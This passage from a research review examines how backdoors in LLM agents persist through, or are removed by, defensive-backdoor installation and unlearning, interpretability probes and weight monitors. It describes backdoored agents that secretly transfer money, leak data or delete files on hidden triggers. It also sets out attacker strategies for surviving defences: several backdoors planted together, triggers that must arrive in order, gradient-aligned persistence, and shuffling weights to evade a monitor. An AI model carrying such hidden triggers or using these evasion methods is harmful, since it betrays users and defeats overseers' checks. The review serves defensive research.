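The attack success rate can fall to zero either because the agent no longer recognises the trigger or because it still recognises the trigger but no longer acts on it. Suppose an agent meets the trigger in 40 tasks, writes the phrase that indicates recognition in 38 of them, and never takes the malicious action. Its recognition rate is 95% and its attack success rate is 0%, but most papers would report only the attack success rate.

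The phrase is artificial, because a real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger. It is also an imperfect measure of recognition. In two of the installation tests, both on badly damaged models, the malicious action was slightly more common than the phrase, so the agent must sometimes have acted without writing it. An agent could also stop writing the phrase while still responding to the trigger internally.

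Each experiment started with a backdoor, A, that represented the attacker's. The defender doesn't know A's trigger or action, so they install a defensive backdoor, B, and then unlearn it. Huang and colleagues excluded pairs in which A and B had the same trigger or the same action, because a defender could match either one only by luck.

### What installing B did to A

That left 115 pairs. In 15 of them, B failed to install, which a defender would notice and could try to fix. The table shows what happened to A in the other 100, before any unlearning.

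| Fate of A | Pairs | Response to A's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | A's action in under 5% of tests, and usually no phrase |
| Rerouted | 19 | The phrase in at least half of tests, but A's action in 5% or fewer |
| Partly kept | 10 | Results between the other categories |
| Fully kept | 15 | A's action in at least half of tests |

The erasure rate is about 56% of the 100 pairs in which B was installed, although the paper's summary reports it as "across 115 experiments".

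These results partly address an earlier worry about defensive backdoors. In chat-model tests by Iwahana and colleagues, unlearning one kind of misbehaviour did not reliably remove another. Here, A disappeared more often than not, even though B's action always differed from A's. Whether the two actions came from the same area of work, such as banking, made no clear difference.

It is less clear how much B itself contributed. Installing B meant two more passes of fine-tuning on data that was half harmless trajectories, and the study has no control in which A's agent received the same amount of clean training without B. Clean training barely affected the agents of Boisvert and colleagues, but it greatly weakened a backdoor in the software-engineering agents studied by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. That backdoor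 made an agent upload a credentials file when it saw a certain comment in code. After 3,000 updates on clean trajectories, attack success had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Some of the 56 erased backdoors might therefore have disappeared without B.

#### How one trigger comes to set off another action

In one of the rerouted pairs, the attacker's backdoor, A, made the agent email an outside party when the user's location was Miaoli, and the defender's backdoor, B, made it delete a file when the location was Montebello. Both backdoors used the phrase for cities. While learning B, the agent learned to follow that phrase with a deletion. If it still writes the phrase for Miaoli, the attacker's trigger still works, but the agent may now delete the file instead of sending the email.

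In terms of the formula, recognition of Miaoli is intact, but training has replaced the action that follows it. A defender who installed B and never unlearned it would leave the attacker with a working trigger. Giving B a harmless action would reduce the damage, but the tests mostly used actions that no user would want.

The name "rerouted" is too strong for many of these pairs, because the category requires only that the phrase survives and A's action doesn't. Huang and colleagues found that A's trigger set off B's action in at least half of tests in only 8 of the 19 pairs. In many of the others, the agent announced the trigger and then did little or nothing about it. They also found rerouting in some "erased" pairs, where the phrase had gone but A's trigger set off B's action. A defender who checked only for A's action or only for the phrase would miss those cases.

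#### Triggers of the same type

When A and B had triggers of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, training on B always erased or rerouted A's attack. This may be because both triggers lead to the same phrase, which makes it hard for the model to take a different action after each one, so training on B overwrites A's action as well. B's action fully took over in 6 of the 10 rerouted pairs with matching trigger types, compared with 2 of the 9 rerouted pairs with different types.

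This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the researchers had drawn the pairs evenly from the nine triggers, about 25 of the 100 pairs would have matching types. The probability that all 15 fully kept backdoors fell among the other 75 by chance would then be about 1%. The researchers sorted the results in several ways before finding this pattern, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

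More importantly, the pattern may not hold for a real attack. An attacker could leave out the phrase or use a different one for each city, which would remove the shared step that the explanation relies on. The chat-model experiments on defensive backdoors suggest that two city triggers might still share some internal signal, but these tests can't separate the effect of that signal from the effect of the phrase. The defender also doesn't know what type of trigger to match.

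### After the defender unlearned B

The defender then trained the agent on tasks that contained B's trigger, using one of two kinds of correct response. In the first kind, the agent just did the user's task. In the second, it named the trigger, refused the malicious action and then did the task.

Both methods worked well on backdoor B, whose action disappeared completely in 37 of 40 runs and remained at 1% to 2% in the other three. Training the agent to do the task left backdoor A's attack success below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs, though ordinary task success fell by about 4 percentage points across the 22. Training it to name the trigger and refuse left A's attack success below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

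These counts overstate how well the unlearning step works. Huang and colleagues note that the 40 runs lean towards pairs in which A no longer persisted after B was installed, so unlearning had less left to remove. A fairer figure would be the share of fully kept backdoors that unlearning removed. In their overall account of the three phases, they report that it removed nearly all the surviving backdoors, which is encouraging, but the 35 successes out of 40 don't measure that.

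The simpler training looks like the better choice, though the evidence is thin. The refusal version would plausibly do worse because it preserves the habit of announcing triggers and changes only what comes next. But with so few runs, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

The refusal runs are also the paper's clearest example of an agent recognizing a trigger without acting on it. In the three models where the researchers report it, the agent still wrote B's phrase in 100% of tests but no longer took B's action. This shows that recognition can persist after the action is gone, but it is weak evidence of what silenced backdoors usually do, because the training explicitly taught the agent to keep writing the phrase. The rerouted pairs are better evidence, since nobody trained those agents to keep announcing A's trigger.

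These results all come from one model and one test environment. The triggers were always in the system prompt or the user's request, so the experiments don't cover a trigger that the agent encounters on a web page halfway through a task. Some of the agents were also poor at their ordinary work. The researchers examined seven of the backdoors at several learning rates, and at the rate used for most of the study, two of the seven left the agent completing at most 4% of its tasks. Removing a backdoor from an agent that barely works may be easier or harder than removing one from a usable agent.

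#### A different teacher

A backdoor's durability may depend on which model the attacker used to generate the poisoned trajectories. Most of the trajectories came from Kimi-K2.5. Huang and colleagues took the five everyday-task backdoors that had best survived B and recreated them with trajectories from another model, Qwen3.7-Max. Before B was installed, both versions fired in 100% of triggered tests. Afterward, the Kimi versions still fired 54% to 77% of the time, while four of the five Qwen versions had disappeared.

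If this holds up, two backdoors that look identical in every behavioural test can differ greatly in how well they withstand further training. But the researchers chose the five Kimi versions because they had survived, and some of that survival may have been luck. If each repeat had the overall 56% chance of erasure, regardless of the teacher, four or more of the five would be erased about 27% of the time. Huang and colleagues present the result only as a tendency. Repeating the Kimi versions with a new random seed would show whether the teacher was responsible.

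### Traces in the internal layers

To see what remained inside a repaired agent, Huang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activations into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer $\ell$, the method computes an average:

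$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging over many prompts leaves the effects that an activation tends to have in general. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

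$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix with which the model turns its final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

The published example is an agent with a backdoor that transfers money when the user connects from a certain range of IP addresses. The researchers read the lens just before the agent began its reply. Before the repair, words related to the trigger dominated the lens output in layers 24 to 35, roughly the last third of the model. The researchers repaired the agent by installing and then unlearning a different backdoor, which responds to formal language. Given the same triggered prompt, the repaired agent behaved normally, and words from the normal reply scored highest in the final layers. However, some trigger-related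 words were still among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

This suggests that the repair redirected the agent without removing everything it had learned about the trigger. A check of the weights, which Huang and colleagues call preliminary, also suggests this. For eight pairs, they compared the 1,000 weights that installing A had changed most with the 1,000 that installing B had changed most. The lists shared at most four weights, even when B erased A. Many of A's largest changes may therefore still be in the model, although B could have altered them by smaller amounts.

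However, the lens example can't show that the repaired agent still recognises the trigger. Trigger-related words were also prominent, right up to the final layer, when the poisoned agent received a harmless IP address. They may appear only because the agent is checking the address, or because fine-tuning made them likely at the start of a reply. The published comparison doesn't include the repaired agent with a harmless address. If the same words appeared in that case, they would be a leftover from the fine-tuning, not a sign of recognition.

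The lens may also have been biased toward finding them. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary pretraining text, whereas Huang and colleagues used 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and unlearning data. Many of those examples contain the recognition phrases, so the average reflects text where the agent often talks about triggers.

Even an unbiased lens gives uncertain evidence about a model's hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and, in its basic form, limited to concepts that fit in a single token. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used it to predict whether a model had silently recognised that it was being tested. Across four benchmarks, the median AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.531 with the original way of reading the lens and 0.717 with a longer word list. On one of the four, even the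 longer list did no better than chance.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the action

Suppose that the repaired agent does still recognise the trigger. Whether this matters depends on whether the remaining signal can still cause the malicious action. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied that distinction in *LLM Forensics*, using the language-switching backdoors mentioned earlier. Their sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of features:

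$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

The vector $b$ is fixed, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $h_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. A feature is a good detector if it is active on triggered prompts and inactive on others, including ordinary requests for translation. To test whether a feature also controls the language switch, the researchers set $h_j$ to zero on triggered prompts and checked whether the model stayed in English. They also added $d_j$ to prompts without the trigger and checked whether the model changed language.

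At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream (which carries information from layer to layer) each contained features that detected the French trigger almost perfectly. Adding features from the attention or feed-forward output made the model switch to French on only about 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 89% for the best feature from the residual stream. In one run, removing selected residual-stream features cut switching on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. In another, the best attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but removing the selected features had no effect on switching.

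Some features near the end of the model were only by-products of the switch to French. The best French feature at layer 31 was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from the trigger. Removing the selected features at that layer did not reduce the switching rate, which was 71% before removal and 77% after. The trigger-related words that the J-lens found in late layers could also be by-products, with no influence on what the agent does.

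With the German trigger, removing residual-stream features could reduce switching to German from 92% to zero, but adding single features to ordinary prompts at the same layer produced almost no German. A signal can therefore be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to cause it. If researchers amplified a leftover trace in an agent and nothing happened, the trace might still be dangerous in combination with something else.

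Antoun and colleagues studied harmless backdoors that still worked, in models that don't call tools. Their results show that a trace can be harmless, but nobody has yet run the same experiment on an agent whose backdoor no longer fires, so the traces in a repaired agent could still be harmful.

### How close to zero is close enough

Small tests may explain part of the dispute, because they can miss a backdoor that still fires occasionally. Huang and colleagues treat a backdoor as erased when it fires in under 5% of tests. Most of their tests of whether a backdoor had been installed used 16, 26 or 40 tasks, depending on the type of work. If the later tests were the same size, an agent that never misbehaved in 16 banking tasks could still have a true attack success rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence.

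The way a model generates its output also affects the count. In the experiments described earlier on unlearning one of eight backdoors, Bouger and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next token and checked the first 25 tokens. A backdoor then scores zero even if its output has only dropped from most probable to second most probable. With random sampling, which is common in practice, it might still fire fairly often.

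A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. At 7%, the rate Zhan and colleagues measured in their largest model after clean fine-tuning, an attacker with 32 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* justifies its more generous "Pass@32" measure on the grounds that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times.

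Zhan and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on harmless tasks, which left the remaining backdoors almost unchanged. The rates went from 8% to 7%, stayed at 20%, and went from 7% to 8%. When they placed the trigger near the start of the task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. That is six more attacks in 100 tests, which could be chance, and installing the backdoor had already cut this model's success on ordinary tasks from 34% to 7%. They also point out that one of Hubinger and colleagues' models inserted slightly more insecure code after reinforcement learning, possibly because of noise or improved ability. Both results suggest that a developer shouldn't expect harmless training to finish removing a backdoor, though neither establishes that it revives one.

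A backdoor can also fail to fire because the model can't yet express it. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* rarely fired straight after pretraining, when the models hadn't learned the conversation format used in the tests. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoors then fired much more often. No one had tried to remove these backdoors, so this isn't evidence that removed backdoors return. But a developer who finds no backdoor in a base model still has to test again after turning it into an agent.

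### Telling a dangerous trace from a harmless one

A more direct test is to measure how quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, starting from models in which various repairs had brought attack success close to zero. They trained each model for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which were poisoned. After two of the best repair methods, attack success returned to more than 80% on average. It stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor and received the same training, so the repaired models must have kept something that made the attack easier to learn.

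Models that the defender repaired with the real trigger and correct labels also resisted relearning. Min and colleagues explain that this kind of repair moves the weights further from the backdoored model, whereas the other methods stop at a nearby point where the backdoor is inactive. If this also holds for defensive backdoors on agents, B should stay gone because the defender unlearned it with its real trigger, but A may come back easily because it disappeared only as a side effect.

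Researchers could easily test this using the thresholds that Boisvert and colleagues measured on τ-bench. They could train a repaired agent on a mixture with 40 poisoned trajectories, too few to plant the backdoor in a clean agent. If the repaired agent leaked, the trace would be dangerous to any developer who keeps collecting training data from sources that an attacker can reach. If the agent needed about 100 poisoned trajectories before it leaked, like any other agent, the trace would add little to the risk that all agents already face.

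An attacker may also be able to exploit what remains of a backdoor without retraining the model. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several defences to image classifiers until the original trigger worked no better than chance. They then searched for other patterns that pushed the model's internal activations in the same direction as the old trigger. These patterns succeeded more than 90% of the time. For agents, the equivalent would be to search after the repair for other cities, phrases or page elements that set off the malicious action.

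A search for inputs that reactivate a silenced backdoor needs a clean model for comparison, because a carefully chosen input can also fool a model that never had a backdoor. When Min and colleagues searched for such inputs to image models, the image changes their first method found also fooled clean models, so they had to add a penalty for changes that did. Likewise, a sentence that makes a repaired agent send data away could be an ordinary prompt injection, unless it works much less well on an agent that never had a backdoor.

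Researchers could also test the trace directly by strengthening it in a repaired agent during harmless tasks and checking whether the malicious call returns. They would need to strengthen the same signal in an agent without a backdoor for comparison, and to test combinations of features because of the German result. If the malicious call never returned, and the repaired agent relearned the backdoor no faster than a clean one, its remaining ability to recognise the trigger would be little cause for concern.

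A developer with a suspect agent can't run most of these tests, because they require the attacker's trigger or examples of the attack. The tests are useful because they show which repair methods leave dangerous traces of known backdoors. A developer who has to repair an unknown backdoor can then choose a method that removed the known ones thoroughly.

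## Do the defences hold when the attacker knows them?

A repair that removed every known backdoor may still fail against an attacker who has read about it. The attacker can build a backdoor, run the published defence on a private copy of the agent, and change the backdoor until it survives. Most results so far come from backdoors whose makers did not do this. The closest experiments on agents change the attack in ways that a knowledgeable attacker might, and some of the defences then do clearly worse, though they don't fail completely. These experiments don't let the attacker train against the defence, so they may understate how much worse the defences would do.

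### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, the attacker knows how the defence works, can train against it, and has to leave the agent useful enough that somebody will deploy it. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_k\big[\text{ASR}\big(D_k(\theta')\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta') \ge U_0 - \epsilon.$$

Here $\theta'$ denotes the backdoored weights, and $D_k(\theta')$ is the agent with the defence in place. $U$ is the task success rate, $U_0$ is the rate for an agent without a backdoor, and $\epsilon$ is a drop too small to arouse suspicion. If the defence is a detector, the attack success rate (ASR) counts only the attacks it misses.

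$k$ is whatever the defender chooses at random and keeps secret, such as the trigger of a defensive backdoor. An attacker can learn the method from a paper but can't look up a trigger the defender hasn't chosen yet, so a test that reveals $k$ to the attacker is stricter than it should be.

The condition on usefulness rules out some attacks that look strong but need no defence, because nobody would deploy the agents they produce. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned agents at several learning rates. At least six of these agents took the malicious action in every triggered test but completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks. The original model completed 50% to 69%, depending on the type of work.

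An attacker who releases a finished model can choose $\theta'$ freely, while one who sells training data controls only some of the trajectories. A defence could hold against the data seller and fail against the model's publisher, so evaluators should state which attacker they are testing against.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys unlearning methods, which make models forget, and sorts attackers by what they know. A black-box attacker can only send prompts. A grey-box attacker also knows something about the model, such as its family or which unlearning method the developer applied, and a white-box attacker has full access. Most published evaluations assume a black-box attacker, which Shankar and colleagues think understates the threat.

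They add that someone who planted a backdoor already knows its trigger, and so can fully exploit the backdoor even through a text-only service. They conclude that a backdoored model would be protected only by "true forgetting", which makes it equivalent to a model trained without the poisoned data. No method they reviewed reliably achieves this. They based this standard on a classification of threats rather than on measurements of attacks. It may be stricter than necessary, since an agent that recognises a trigger but can no longer act on it may be harmless.

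### Measured and predicted failures

The table separates defences that did worse in an experiment from those for which there is only an argument or a prediction. It omits guardrail models and clean fine-tuning because they mostly failed on the data-leaking agents before any attacker adapted to them.

| Defence | What the attacker knew or changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory detector | Researchers disguised the text it looks for, then retrained it | Caught 99% of attacks | Measured: caught 65% |
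| Installing a defensive backdoor | The attacker plants two to four backdoors together | Erased 56% | Measured: erased 36% |
| Unlearning the defensive backdoor | The attacker plants two to four backdoors together | Cleared 21 of 22 | Measured: cleared 19 of 21 |
| ReAgent's two consistency checks | Nothing about the checks | Missed 2% to 48% of attacks | No adaptive test reported |
| Weight monitor | Nothing about the monitor | Caught 67% to 100% of attacks on chat models | Predicted: an attacker could evade it |
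| Unlearning one backdoor to remove others | Nothing about the defence | Removed some and left others almost intact | Predicted: an attacker could choose the kind that stays |
| Trigger search | The attacker requires several triggers in order | One scanner caught 41 of 47 backdoored models | Predicted: the search gets harder |

### Checks on reasoning, trajectories and weights

ReAgent argues that an attacker who knows the defence still faces the dilemma described earlier, because a backdoor that avoids one check is exposed to the other. Li and colleagues don't test this on an attacker who knows about both checks, but the existing attack designs they reuse allow a partial test. An attacker who knew only about the step-by-step check would write the malicious step into the agent's thought. Backdoors of that kind escaped the two checks combined less often than those that left the thought alone.

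A better-informed attacker would choose a malicious action that the request could justify, because Li and colleagues admit that ReAgent struggles with such actions. This restricts what the attacker can do. A request to count the errors in a log file can't justify deleting every text file, so an attacker who wants to destroy data may find the checks hard to avoid. Biased purchases and leaks disguised as searches are much easier to fit into a task. An adaptive test of ReAgent should therefore report how much harm the attacks that evade it can do, as well as how many there are.

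Fernandez Arias and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test of a trajectory detector when they rewrote the encrypted fragments as ordinary English words. Such a disguise could be more effective than their test suggests, because they retrained the detector on the disguised attacks, which a defender who meets a new disguise couldn't do. It could also be less effective, because they edited the logs after the runs had finished, so no agent read the disguised text. The agents had ignored the encrypted fragments as noise, but English words might have distracted them and caused the attack to fail.

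The disguise was also fairly mild, since the rewritten fragments still made the tool outputs about a third longer. The gradient-boosting detector depended on that extra length to work on unfamiliar tools. When trained on the weather, news and geography runs and tested on the database runs, it scored an F1 of 0.829 with length features and 0.026 without them.

In familiar environments, the disguise only lowered the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's F1 from 0.905 to 0.895. But when the model was trained only on database runs and tested on the other tools, the disguise lowered its F1 from 0.639 to 0.247. Its AUROC in that test was still 0.936, so resetting the threshold, as suggested earlier, might recover much of the loss.

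Zhong and Raghunathan state outright that their weight monitor is "not adversarially robust". The monitor subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which makes sense only if both models keep their internal units in the same order. An attacker could shuffle the units without changing what the model does, and the subtraction would then produce noise. Zhong and Raghunathan offer this as a prediction, along with a check that would expose it, which is to measure the size of the difference. If $P$ is a random reordering of the rows of a weight matrix $W$ and the rows are roughly unrelated to one another, then

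$$\lVert W - PW \rVert \approx \sqrt{2}\, \lVert W \rVert.$$

The difference would be larger than the weights themselves, whereas fine-tuning normally changes weights by a small fraction. A defender who saw such a large difference would know that somebody had tampered with the model, but not what the trigger was.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, which would help a defender who has no clean base model. It detected the attacks perfectly in some models and did little better than chance in others.

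### Several backdoors in one agent

Huang and colleagues planted two, three or four backdoors in each agent, which they consider an obvious strategy for an attacker. This is a stronger attack than a single backdoor, but it isn't fully adaptive because they didn't tune the backdoors against the defence. Of the 37 backdoors they planted this way, 30 fired in at least 95% of tests with the trigger and under 5% of tests without it.

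The defender then installed a defensive backdoor, as in the single-backdoor experiments. It erased the attacker's backdoor in 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56 of 100 for single backdoors. Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or partly kept, so fewer could still carry out the original attack in full than the erasure rate suggests. The same defensive backdoor could also erase one backdoor in an agent while another survived.

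Huang and colleagues suggest that backdoors installed together reinforce one another. If all the results were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but many of the 78 cases share an agent, so the evidence is weaker than that. A simpler explanation is that agents with several backdoors had more poisoned training to undo, if each extra backdoor brought its own poisoned examples.

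The erasure rate per backdoor makes the defence look better than it is, because an attacker needs only one backdoor to survive. If the defence had a 36% chance of erasing each of four backdoors, independently of the others, it would erase all four less than 2% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the outcomes are probably correlated in practice.

Unlearning the defensive backdoor made up most of the earlier shortfall. Afterwards, the attack success rate was below 5% for 19 of the attacker's 21 backdoors, against 21 of 22 in the comparable test on single backdoors. The samples are too small to show whether planting several backdoors made any difference at this stage. Some of the 19 may already have disappeared when the defender installed the defensive backdoor.

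Huang and colleagues then considered a defender who has discovered one of the attacker's triggers and unlearns that backdoor directly. They unlearned every backdoor in nine sets this way, each time testing the other backdoors in the same set.

| Backdoors in the agent | Other backdoors below 5% attack success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 30 of 36 |
| All sets | 52 of 60 |

The overall figure of 87% is encouraging for a defender who finds one trigger and doesn't know whether there are more. However, the published counts imply that between 6 and 8 of the 27 unlearning runs left at least one other backdoor working in 5% or more of tests.

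Unlearning the trigger based on a range of IP addresses was the least effective at removing other backdoors. In one agent, a backdoor that transferred money after a request in French still fired every time afterwards. Unlearning a city, language or formal-tone trigger nearly always removed the others. Huang and colleagues used the same training schedule and learning rate throughout, so a different schedule might have removed more backdoors.

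Given these results, a developer who finds a trigger has good reason to unlearn it rather than block inputs that contain it, because blocking would leave any other backdoors in place.

### Triggers that must arrive in order

An attacker can also prepare for the tests a developer runs before deployment. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that requires several triggers in a fixed order. Its attacker fully controls training and offers the finished agent to other people. The test agents shop in WebShop, a simulated online store, and the attacker's goal is to make them buy the most expensive item.

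The first trigger is in the user's request, and the later ones are in the pages that the shop returns. In the three-step version, the whole attack requires

$$t_1 \in q, \qquad t_2 \in o_1, \qquad t_3 \in o_2,$$

where $q$ is the request and $o_i$ is the observation after step $i$. The agent takes the first malicious step when it sees $t_1$, but goes on to the second only if $t_2$ follows. If an expected trigger is missing or arrives out of order, the agent backs out and returns to the user's task.

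Qiu and colleagues tested four text models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one model that also reads images. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time with the complete chain, but the agents almost never continued it when only part of the chain was present. The backdoored agents also did their ordinary work at least as well as before and coped better with distracting pages. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to training data that included many unexpected situations. A developer comparing agents on a benchmark would therefore have some reason to prefer the backdoored one.

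An ordered trigger can sometimes be recovered. Shen and colleagues had considerable success recovering a trigger of four words in a set order, but all four had to appear in the same prompt. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, a search that examines one prompt at a time could find at most the first trigger. It might not recognise even that one, because the first malicious step could be an ordinary search of the shop.

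The test environment may matter more than the search method. The later triggers are on pages that the malicious steps lead to, so in the real shop one odd token in the request could set off the whole chain. A defender with an accurate copy of the shop could therefore try each token in turn. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that means running 150,000 tasks, which takes a lot of compute but is far more practical than testing every combination of three tokens. In a simplified sandbox with different pages, the second trigger would never appear, so the agent would return to its task and pass the test.

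That retreat could itself be a clue to the backdoor, since the agent starts on a course that the request doesn't explain and then abandons it. It would be a weak clue, because agents without a backdoor also change course.

A chain of triggers would also complicate an investigation after an incident. The replay method suggested earlier repeatedly halves the part of the log under suspicion, but with three triggers spread through the log, the malicious call could disappear whichever half the operator replaced. The operator would have to locate each trigger separately while leaving the other two in place. For a log of 20,000 tokens, this would take about 45 replays instead of 15, if the backdoor fires every time.

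However, the chain does not disguise the final purchase. Many shoppers give a price limit that the most expensive item would often exceed, so a monitor that compares each purchase with the request might well stop the attack. This backdoor therefore seems better suited to passing tests before deployment than to evading monitoring afterwards.

### Backdoors built to survive further training

Huang and colleagues tested ordinary backdoors, which they contrast with those in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026). In that paper, Cui, Han and colleagues designed backdoors to last through several rounds of later fine-tuning by aligning the gradients of the poisoned examples with those of clean tasks.

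The earlier formula for clean fine-tuning shows why this should help the attacker. Clean training weakens a backdoor only if $\nabla B_t \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}$ is positive, where $B_t$ is the average log-probability of the malicious action on triggered inputs. The loss on poisoned examples falls as $B_t$ rises, so its gradient points along $-\nabla B_t$. If this gradient aligns with $\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$, the product is negative, and training that improves the agent's ordinary work also strengthens the backdoor.

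Most of the agents described earlier kept their backdoors through clean fine-tuning, even though the backdoors weren't designed to survive it. Such a design would matter more in cases like the software-engineering agents of Zhan and colleagues, where clean training greatly weakened the backdoor. A developer can't count on the same effect if the attacker has prepared for clean training.

The attacker has to guess what the later training will look like, because the alignment holds only for data that produces similar gradients. Unlearning a defensive backdoor uses examples that contain a trigger, and their gradients may point in a quite different direction. A backdoor built to outlast clean training might therefore disappear when the defender unlearns another backdoor. This is a prediction from the formula, and testing it would require combining the attack of Cui and colleagues with the defence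 that Huang and colleagues studied.

### Backdoors unlike those the defender practises on

Bouger and colleagues proposed removing unknown backdoors by unlearning known ones. They warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal changes the model very differently from the removal of common backdoors, so unlearning the common ones would leave it in place.

They make this prediction in their paper's ethics statement without testing it directly, but some of their measurements support it. The backdoors that write a fixed sentence barely weakened when the researchers unlearned other kinds of backdoors. Some backdoors also persisted after Huang and colleagues unlearned the IP trigger, which suggests that agents can show a similar pattern.

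The attacker can also measure the difference, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. Before releasing the model, the attacker can practise removing the backdoor from a private copy, test the result with the trigger, and compare it with the removal of common backdoors.

The attacker doesn't know which backdoors the defender will practise on, though. Choosing them at random, and using several different kinds as Iwahana and colleagues suggested, should make it harder to design a backdoor that differs from all of them. The experiments on agents also partly address the warning. The defensive backdoor always had a different trigger and a different action from the attacker's, yet installing it erased more than half of the single backdoors. But a real attacker has a much wider choice of backdoors than these experiments covered. Both sides drew from the same nine triggers and seven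 actions, and every backdoor made the agent announce its trigger in a fixed phrase.

Even an attacker with no new technique could build many backdoors, run the defence on each with different defensive backdoors, and release the one that survives most often. In the tests on single backdoors, 15 of 100 fully survived the installation of a defensive backdoor. Selection could help the attacker a lot if some backdoors are harder to remove whatever the defender installs. It would help little if the 15 survived only because of a lucky pairing with a particular defensive backdoor, since the defender will choose a new one. The earlier comparison of two teacher models weakly suggests that some backdoors are inherently harder to remove, although luck could also explain that result.

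Researchers could test this on the existing test bed by selecting the backdoors that best survive one set of defensive backdoors, then measuring how well they survive a new set. They should then unlearn the defensive backdoors too, because that step removed nearly all the surviving backdoors in earlier tests, where none had been selected for toughness.
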